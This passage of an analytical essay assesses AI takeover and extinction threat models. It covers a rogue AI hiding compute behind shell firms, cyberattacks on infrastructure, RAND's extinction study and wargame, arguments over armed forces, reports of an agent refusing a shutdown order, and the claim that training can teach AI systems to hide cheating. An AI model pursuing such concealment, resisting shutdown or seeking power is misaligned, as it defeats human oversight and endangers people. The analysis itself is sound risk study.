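Every step in the chain has the same weakness. A bank can freeze an account, a hosting company can delete a server, and a court can seize a building. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but whoever sells the AI chips or land still has to deliver them. An AI's wealth therefore depends on permissions that other people can withdraw on suspicion alone, and the AI has to keep all of those people satisfied. Karnofsky concedes that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for AI systems, but he doesn't think it should be much comfort.

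A larger population of AIs would be harder to hide. Karnofsky writes that a huge population could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. The servers might fit, but they would need power and cooling. According to an estimate reported by The Decoder, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If those chips could run 300 million copies at full speed, each copy would take about 33 watts. A hidden site drawing 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, could run 300,000 copies in theory and 15,000 to 90,000 at realistic speeds.

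That would still be a formidable organisation. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. But the AI organisation would be thousands of times smaller than the population Karnofsky's argument relies on. With hardware like today's, an AI force couldn't easily be both secret and comparable to humanity in numbers.

One of Karnofsky's two replies is that many of the people involved would not know whom they were serving. He mentions people who unwittingly manufacture robots with hidden back doors. An AI could likewise have one firm rent the servers, another sign a lease and a third install the equipment, and each would see an ordinary client who pays on time. This answers Lee's point about loyalty and removes most of the danger of being reported. The electricity bill would remain a problem, however, and a single investigator who connected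 the firms could close them all.

The other reply is more troubling because the AI systems would not need to hide. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making them numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would deliberately run hundreds of millions of copies and give them real decisions to make. Like a discontented population, the systems would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win. Banks would have no reason to freeze the accounts the systems used, because those accounts would belong to respectable firms.

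People have begun to hand over authority in this way. Slashdot reported that Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion in September 2026, a platform that lets owners have AI agents run a business with access to email, phones and banking. Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business and see where it fails. He guesses that AI could run something like Walmart in about two years, which seems optimistic given the results at his own shops.

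When an AI holds authority openly, its owner can inspect the accounts and take the authority back, a safeguard that a secret headquarters lacks. The agent might not cooperate, though. Lichtenberg reported that when journalists at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, one of them told it to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. It had also refused to buy firearms and had rejected a forged letter claiming official approval, so its refusal to shut down may just have been sensible caution towards someone with no right to give the order. A secure agent has to ignore strangers who tell it to stop, but people still need it to obey a genuine order.

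Andon Labs could close its café tomorrow and lose very little, and a bank could cut off Mona without harming anyone but two baristas. A company whose agents handled its payroll, purchasing and customers would have the same legal right to switch them off, but it would have to stop trading while it found and trained people to take over. Managers who only suspected a problem would have a strong reason to wait for proof, and the agents would be preparing many of the records the managers checked.

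## Cyberattacks that reached physical systems

An AI that could not hire people or win over a willing owner might instead break into the computers that run machinery. Past attacks by people give some idea of what this can achieve. For the 2023 essay in Understanding AI, Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, to name the most important such attacks of the previous 15 years. Middelsteadt named the Stuxnet worm in Iran, a blackout in Ukraine and an attack that closed a fuel pipeline in the United States. Lee concluded that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat.

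### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010. It almost certainly targeted the Natanz plant, where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reproduces parts of a 2012 New York Times report in which participants attributed the operation to the United States and Israel.

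The idea dates from 2006, and the first centrifuges spun out of control in 2008. In between, the two countries' agencies mapped the plant's control systems and tested the attack on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered with its nuclear programme. The programming alone probably took five to ten people at least six months, according to Baezner and Robin's *Stuxnet* (2018). Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm inside, perhaps without knowing it.

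The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the control room displayed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, which had recently held 8,692. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) says Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation but can't be confirmed as the cause, because these machines often failed anyway. At the normal failure rate of up to 10% a year, the plant could have lost about 870 in a year without any sabotage. The participants' account puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, which doesn't match UN inspectors' records.

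Iran recovered quickly. The inspectors' cameras filmed workers hauling out crates of broken equipment and then bringing in hundreds of new machines, although sanctions banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment. Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that uranium production was expected to have held steady or risen slightly over the year. But Albright and colleagues found that about 1,000 centrifuges' worth of capacity in the worst-hit part of the plant was still idle in August 2010, and Iran briefly halted all enrichment at Natanz that November.

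Two of the world's most capable governments spent years on Stuxnet, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it. Experts disagree about whether later attackers would have to work as hard. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, relays an estimate that well over half of the development cost went on hiding the attack, which suggests that less secretive attackers could spend less. Lindsay concludes from the same case that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder, and defence easier, than people generally assume. A rogue AI would probably need the secrecy, at least at first, because discovery could get it shut down.

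### The Ukrainian blackout

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes and disconnected more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks including this one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

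CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) traces the preparation to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access. They may then have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks, learning how everything worked. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security organisations SANS and E-ISAC, rates this study as the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of their tools.

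The power companies restored service by switching to manual operation. The attackers had tried to prevent this by wiping computers and permanently disabling communications equipment at substations. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The damage outlasted the blackout, and about two months later all three companies were still running under constraints, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. SANS and E-ISAC still rated the effect on Ukraine's whole power system as low, because the attack reached few of the country's customers and didn't last long.

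### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer from DarkSide, a criminal gang that had encrypted the company's files. The gang had entered through an old remote-access account that Colonial had not meant to leave in use. A month later, investigators still didn't know how the gang had obtained the login.

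Colonial's staff closed the pipeline themselves after DarkSide's attack, because they could not tell how far the intruders had got and wanted to protect the separate network that controls the fuel. They shut down all 5,500 miles in about 15 minutes, according to the chief executive's account to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021).

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown lasted five days and halted a system that carries 2.5 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021). Reuters' *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack* reported that petrol prices jumped and panic buying left some areas short of fuel. Within hours of the shutdown, employees had some local lines running by hand. They drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline and took readings in person until the control network was back. The company began returning all its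 lines to service on the evening of May 12. Colonial had paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department later recovered, according to Tucker and Fox's *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (2021).

### Disrupting a machine and using it

None of these attackers ran the machinery for their own benefit, which would have been much harder than stopping it. Stuxnet's makers could break centrifuges, but they could not have made Natanz enrich uranium for them, because that would have taken a steady supply of uranium, spare parts and cooperative technicians. The attackers in Ukraine controlled the switches until workers bypassed the computers. DarkSide came closest to benefiting from its access, but it lost most of the ransom.

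An AI needs electricity and working networks too, and blacking out a city would not supply them. Disruption could still serve as a threat or delay people who were trying to shut the AI down. In the Colonial case, a gang that had reached only office computers still caused a fuel shortage, because the company could not be sure that the gang had gone no further.

Computers are the main exception, because an intruder who takes over a server can run programs on it, as OpenAI's agents did on dozens of Hugging Face's machines. A hijacker could also use a drone or self-driving car, at least until it needed repairs. As people automate more machinery and connect it to networks, intruders could use more of it rather than just break it.

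### What AI changes

Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, summarises a dispute about how much cyberattacks can achieve. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. Stuxnet fits this well, since it took years to prepare and its makers still lost control of it when it escaped from Natanz and spread to tens of thousands of computers. Jason Healey replies that attackers can hit many systems at once, that the effects of repeated attacks add up, and that governments have achieved little partly because they have been unwilling to take bigger risks. A hostile AI might accept risks that governments have avoided.

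AI could also weaken the trade-off by supplying skilled labour. The lowest estimate for programming Stuxnet is 30 to 60 months of one person's work, which is very little for millions of AI copies. In Ukraine, several people operated the switches remotely, and AI agents might do the same at hundreds of companies at once. But the Stuxnet attack also needed centrifuges to practise on and a person to carry the worm into the plant, and extra programmers would not have supplied either.

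AI has already sped up the discovery of software flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

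Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), so a rich company can keep up to some extent, but many others cannot. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

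In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework applies this level, for example, to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's statement does not establish that the model could do this.

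Counting software flaws may also miss much of the danger to infrastructure. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers in Ukraine had exploited one. The attackers tricked employees into letting them in, then used stolen logins and the companies' own remote-control tools. DarkSide used a forgotten account. Fixing every known flaw probably wouldn't have stopped either attack, and an AI that was good at deceiving employees could do similar damage without finding any new flaws.

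### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An AI attack would also differ from the earlier three because people might not know at first that an AI was behind it. The American research organisation RAND explored this problem in 2025 by running the same crisis exercise four times. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former US government officials and most of the rest policy analysts. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

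The scenario, called "Robot Insurgency", began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

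The players' choice of response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

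The players could not prepare to fight China while asking for its help. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only the dangerous ones.

Past attacks suggest that a week might not be long enough to establish what happened and who was responsible. The Iranians initially attributed their broken centrifuges to other causes, as Stuxnet's makers had intended. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia soon after the blackout, but American prosecutors took almost five years to bring charges. An AI could exploit this delay by planting false evidence against a rival government, and its opponents might then spend the first days of the crisis preparing to fight each other.

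RAND wrote the AI agents' takeover of factories into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that AI agents could do this. Many players thought that an effective response might be almost impossible by the second half, but RAND had also written in the agents' spread through the world's computers. The exercise does show how experienced officials might reason under that kind of uncertainty. Their disagreement about China did not depend on how capable the AI was.

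### Would it still be a nuisance?

Lee's estimate works out to 20 major attacks a year, 100 times the past rate of three in 15 years. If each were ten times as bad as the Ukrainian blackout, it might cut off 2.25 million customers for several hours. Twenty such blackouts a year, scattered around the world, would be expensive and would kill some people, but they would leave governments and power companies in charge. "Nuisance" is too mild a word for that, though Lee is right that it would not threaten humanity's survival.

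The estimate is much less convincing if the attacks happen at once. Suppose a country has 50 repair crews, and each needs three hours to restore a substation. They could restore power after an attack on 50 substations in three hours. A hundred such attacks on different days would cause a hundred three-hour blackouts. If all hundred came on the same day, the crews would have 5,000 substations to restore, and the last customers would wait 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. By then hospitals could be running out of generator fuel, and the crews might have trouble finding fuel for their trucks.

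One attack missing from Middelsteadt's list did hit many places at once. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread around the world and cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion. American prosecutors blame the same group of Russian officers. A hospital network in Pennsylvania could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. NotPetya's victims recovered, but they could get outside help because most of the world's computers still worked.

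Lee's multiplication also includes only the damage an attack does directly. At Colonial, fuel stopped flowing because the company shut down its own pipeline, and in the RAND exercise the players were ready to treat a Chinese attack as an act of war. If they had blamed China for what the AI agents did, the resulting war could have killed far more people than the 26 who died in Los Angeles.

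## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

A war that began with a mistaken accusation could kill billions of people without causing human extinction. In their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

In RAND's study, a collapse of civilisation that left a few thousand people alive would not count as extinction. Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They hoped to disprove it, and tested it against nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change.

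This design avoids the dispute about motives. In the chain of conflict, means and failed response, the researchers set the probability of conflict at 100%, and they counted only extinction as a catastrophe. People can therefore use the results whether they think a hostile AI is very unlikely or certain.

### Why the last survivors are so hard to reach

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The number of survivors is simple to work out:

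Survivors = population × (1 − share killed)

For a population of 8 billion, this gives:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. It would be far worse than any plague in history, but would still leave more than enough survivors for humanity to continue.

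The distance between people protects them, as does their large number, because a disease kills only those it reaches. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but one person in 1,000 never caught it, eight million people would survive. Some would already be in remote places, and others would hear about the pandemic and isolate themselves.

The three researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries together own more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, there would be too few to target everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

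Vermeer writes that engineered pathogens could probably be deadly enough to cause extinction, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that the AI would have to find isolated communities and destroy them in some other way. The researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

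Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, so its industry could produce enough of the gases. An AI would have to organise that production and hide it from international monitoring. The researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not say how an AI would help bring it about.

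The results only partly supported the hypothesis. The study found that one of the three dangers would not lead to extinction, left another undecided, and found that the third could if someone managed an enormous industrial project in secret. Vermeer's summary, that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, is fair. The headline on his article, that "a little math" would show it wasn't easy, makes the result sound more comforting than it is.

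The researchers mostly considered one method at a time. They acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Two methods that each spared one person in 1,000 would together spare one in a million, or about 8,000 people, if surviving one were independent of surviving the other. But the same remote communities would tend to survive both, so the number of survivors would be higher.

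### What the AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to carry out any of these plans. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles. It would have to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because society would collapse before the last survivors died. If any of these were missing, he says, the attempt would fail.

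This list supports much of what Timothy B. Lee had argued two years earlier about the need for physical assets and accomplices. But the four requirements are not independent. An AI very good at persuading people could get them to operate the chemical plants, so the third ability might give it the second. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that somebody will create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

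The first requirement is the most open to challenge. The researchers concluded that none of their three scenarios could happen unintentionally, which is believable for those three. But many people who expect extinction think it would be a side effect of some other goal. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superintelligence kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its plan to cover prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. The AI already runs most of the world's industry by then, so the hard part for it comes much earlier than the killing. The RAND study did not test a scenario like this.

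### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about such dangers, made a related objection the month after the report came out. It agreed with RAND that asking what an AI could do is more useful than asking what it would want. But it thought RAND had tested the wrong scenario, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they mean to rule.

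The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The Observatory calculated that the attackers had to kill only about 0.01% of the population to gain control of the rest. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

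Unlimited time would remove most of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI that ruled the world would not have to hide greenhouse gas production, since nobody could stop it. It could search for isolated communities for centuries, and build machines to replace its human workers before it got rid of them. It might not need weapons. If it made each generation half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would become fewer than 8,000 after 20 generations, or about 600 years.

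The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an AI would limit itself to three methods. That is true, but any other sudden attack would also have to reach billions of scattered people. The point about time is much stronger because it applies to every method.

The reply doesn't establish how the AI would take control. When Rotterdam burned, a German army was already in the Netherlands, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. The Dutch commanders surrendered to an enemy that could plainly carry out its threat. The bombing therefore shows how few people a conqueror with an army and an air force may need to kill, but not how something that began as a program on rented computers would get those forces.

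The Observatory suggested that an AI might manipulate people through the media until they no longer wanted to resist, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to hire whomever it needed. Karnofsky describes much the same digital channels, and they raise the same doubts about whether accomplices would stay loyal and whether the AI could keep the money.

The way the Dutch occupation ended favours the Observatory's position. Foreign armies drove the Germans out after five years, but if an AI took control of the whole world, no free country would be left to send an army.

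### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar question in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, though he expects them to become superintelligent eventually. He argues that even if they were already superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

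He adds that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work, even though they are in effect predicting one. He also blames them for making AI companies richer, because investors put in more money after each new warning. That may be a good reason to dislike the warnings, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

Marcus thinks the best attempt at an explanation is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Marcus admires the book as a call to take the risks seriously, but finds it unconvincing on how a superintelligence would kill everyone. The *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, which quotes the thesis, makes the same criticism.

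Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, observes in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks the proportions should be reversed, because he has always assumed that a superintelligence was possible but doubts that it could move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation by 2030, or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

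RAND's findings partly support Marcus and Kaveh. Three researchers looked for detailed routes from motive to extinction and found all three routes extremely difficult, but they could not rule out two of those routes. Marcus therefore goes further than that evidence allows when he calls such scenarios "absurd". His earlier verdict on the book, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was closer to what RAND found.

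### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares address the question in their sixth chapter, "We'd Lose". It covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead, according to *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But their main answer is that people can predict the outcome without predicting the method. The book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", according to *Resources for Introduction*, and a game of chess illustrates the difference. An amateur who plays against a leading chess program can't predict which moves will beat him, since he would have to play as well as the program to do so, but he can be confident that he will lose.

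Chess players make such predictions with numbers. Each player has a rating based on past results, and the usual formula for the score that player A can expect against player B is:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If A's rating is 800 points higher, the formula gives 0.99. The calculation doesn't require specifying any moves.

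Yudkowsky has another comparison for cases in which the weaker side doesn't know the rules. If somebody sent the design for an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people there might manage to build it, but the cold air would still surprise them because they didn't know the law of nature the machine relied on. A superintelligence might likewise use some fact about the world that nobody has discovered. On this view, a list of three known dangers is little help in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

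This is a good reply to critics who demand the exact plan, but a weaker one to those who doubt that greater intelligence would win at all. The rating formula works because the two players have records in the same game and start with equal pieces. If the program started without its queen, a strong human player might well beat it. A rogue AI would start without factories, soldiers or legal authority, which is a larger handicap than a missing queen. It might be clever enough to overcome this, but we can't infer that from a chess rating.

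Kaveh rejects the comparison because every plan in the physical world faces delays and shortages that don't exist on a chessboard. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the reviewer suspects that battles and elections are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict and control perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the AI only has to do better than its opponents. But an AI planning a secret attack on everyone gets far fewer chances to correct its mistakes than a government fighting a long war, so uncertainty would hurt it more.

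Other critics point out that people who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of the steps towards it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone who says a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb would destroy a city.

Yudkowsky and Soares can point to some steps of this kind. Their post for the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username), lists the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion and a similar one involving Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. We would expect to see such events early on if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI systems escaping control. But these events are not yet steps towards killing anyone, and none gave an AI lasting control of anything physical.

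The chess comparison also doesn't establish that AI would cause human extinction, which is the question RAND studied. A player wins by trapping the king, and the loser often has many pieces left on the board. So even if the cleverer side is bound to win, the comparison predicts that people would lose control, but leaves open whether they would die. The book's argument for extinction therefore depends on its second premise. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, summarises that premise as the claim that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect.

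### If killing everyone is harder than ruling them

According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, advocates of AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether humanity would then die out. People outside that group dispute even the first claim. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

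The disagreement is easier to follow if the two routes to extinction are kept apart:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction after takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction by direct attack)

RAND's findings are mainly about the chance that a direct attack succeeds without an AI takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that most of the danger lies in the chance of a takeover and the chance of extinction after one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 10%, the chance of extinction after one is 20%, and the chance of a successful direct attack without one is 0.1%. The total risk of extinction is then about 2.1%. Someone who concluded from RAND's findings that a direct attack was impossible would lower the total only to 2%. Halving the chance of a takeover would lower it to about 1.1%.

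After a takeover, people could no longer resist, so their survival would depend on the AI's goals, which RAND deliberately left out of its study.

Disempowerment also requires fewer of the abilities on Vermeer's list. An AI that wanted only to rule would not need extinction as an objective, and it could keep its human maintainers. It would still need people's help and some control over important physical systems. Ruling would also be difficult in its own way, because billions of living people could rebel and the AI would have to prevent this for as long as it ruled.

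The two dangers call for different precautions. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would be worthwhile even if no AI ever turned hostile, and they would make a direct attack harder. But they would do almost nothing to stop an AI that gained power through companies and governments that had come to rely on it. People would have to notice that they were losing control while they could still reverse it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs.

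Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His study strengthens that argument if extinction is the only catastrophe considered. But anyone who also wants to avoid permanent rule by machines has to weigh the benefits against that danger too, and RAND's figures on warheads, pathogens and gases can't be used to estimate its likelihood.

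## Whether AI could take control of armed forces

An AI that wanted to rule people would have to deal with the armed forces that could stop it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler argues that this is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He takes the recent escapes and hacks by AI agents seriously, but doubts that they are early steps towards an AI overthrowing governments by force.

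In his account, an AI could gain military power in three ways:

- It could seize existing weapons. In the usual version of the story, it takes over drones and other systems that the armed forces have already put under AI control.
- It could build new weapons, either in automated factories or by persuading people to make them.
- It could get commanders to stand down. It might threaten, blackmail or persuade them, or gain control of something so powerful, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that resistance seems too risky.

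Existing weapons would be hard to seize partly because there are so many of them in so many places. The United States has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, and thousands of tanks and artillery pieces. Most of this equipment is guarded, needs a crew and has no internet connection. Steckler once commanded a company, one of hundreds, and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

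That is convincing for the first days of a conflict. Over weeks, helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, and an AI that controlled civilian networks could interfere with all three. This could ground the helicopters, but it would not give the AI any of its own.

An AI could seize far more if the armed forces replaced their crewed equipment with networked, autonomous machines. Steckler expects the change to take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns made horse cavalry obsolete. US nuclear command computers relied on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 but was still flying it almost four decades later.

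*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the causes of delay in the military's adoption of AI into eight groups, including technical problems, military culture and weak manufacturing. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

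### Do the obstacles multiply?

Steckler concedes that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles. His argument is that it would have to overcome all of them, and that the improbabilities compound. Suppose that four things protect a country's weapons: they need crews, they are offline, they run on narrow software that no general-purpose AI controls, and replacing them is slow. If each protection has a 30% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance that all four disappear is:

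0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

Multiplying the four probabilities is valid only if the protections disappear independently, and they probably don't. An AI that could operate weapons much better than people would give armed forces a reason to remove the crews, connect the weapons, run them on a few general-purpose models and buy them faster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such an AI appears and removes all four protections. If it does not appear, each protection independently has a 12.5% chance of disappearing.

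| Assumption | Chance that each protection disappears | Chance that all four disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The four are independent | 30% | 0.8% |
| One capability can remove them all | 30% | 20% |

In this invented example, someone could agree with Steckler about every obstacle and still be wrong about the total by a factor of 25. RAND describes a civilian case in which dexterous, mobile robots with powerful onboard computers become common, and a single software update might put millions of them under a hostile AI's control. RAND adds that existing security practices could reduce this risk if people applied them properly.

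An AI would need only one of the three ways of gaining military power to work. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 14%.

Other connections between the obstacles support Steckler's position. If people caught an AI tampering with one weapon system, they would guard the rest much more closely, so a failure at any step could end the whole attempt. He also expects the physical changes to take long enough for the world to become more alert to AI risks.

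The difficulty of taking control also affects whether an AI would try. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic analyses of the danger rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much more complicated.

So the multiplication can't settle whether AI could take control of armed forces. That depends mostly on whether the forces will choose to remove their own protections, and Steckler's critics think they will.

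### Why armed forces might hand over control

Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that people will need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. She compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers likewise now need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can discover them. Cotra expects this dependence to spread to fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's armed forces depend completely on AI for protection against everyone else's AI-run forces.

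Developers would probably have trained all these systems in similar ways, so the systems might share faults. Cotra suggests that if the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems' goals differed. The scenario *AI 2027* includes such a deal.

Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with Cotra, described a cruder version on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025. In this "sudden robot coup", as he calls it, the United States builds a vast autonomous army to compete with China, and China does the same. Both countries are satisfied with their armies until the armies seize power. Greenblatt says this wouldn't require very superhuman abilities. Steckler also cites a takeover scenario from the researcher Carl Shulman and, as a summary of the field, a 2026 LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use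 killer robots to take over*.

The 2 million troops could obstruct an AI takeover only while they operate the weapons. In these scenarios, their own commanders would have replaced them with machines, so nobody would have to break into a base. Testing the machines before deployment might not help much. Greenblatt told Patel that when developers punish the cheating they catch, they may also train AI systems to hide it for longer and under closer inspection. A robot army trained this way could pass its trials and serve well for years.

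Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains that an army loses a check on corrupt orders when it replaces people with perfectly obedient machines. An order such as "take this island" passes down a hierarchy, and officers at each level break it into smaller orders until somebody steers a ship or fires a gun. The system works because subordinates obey, but they can also question an order, carry it out slowly or, in rare cases, refuse it as plainly unlawful. This stops a corrupt order from spreading through the whole force. Without that check, one hacked, disloyal or misaligned commander at the top could corrupt every unit below.

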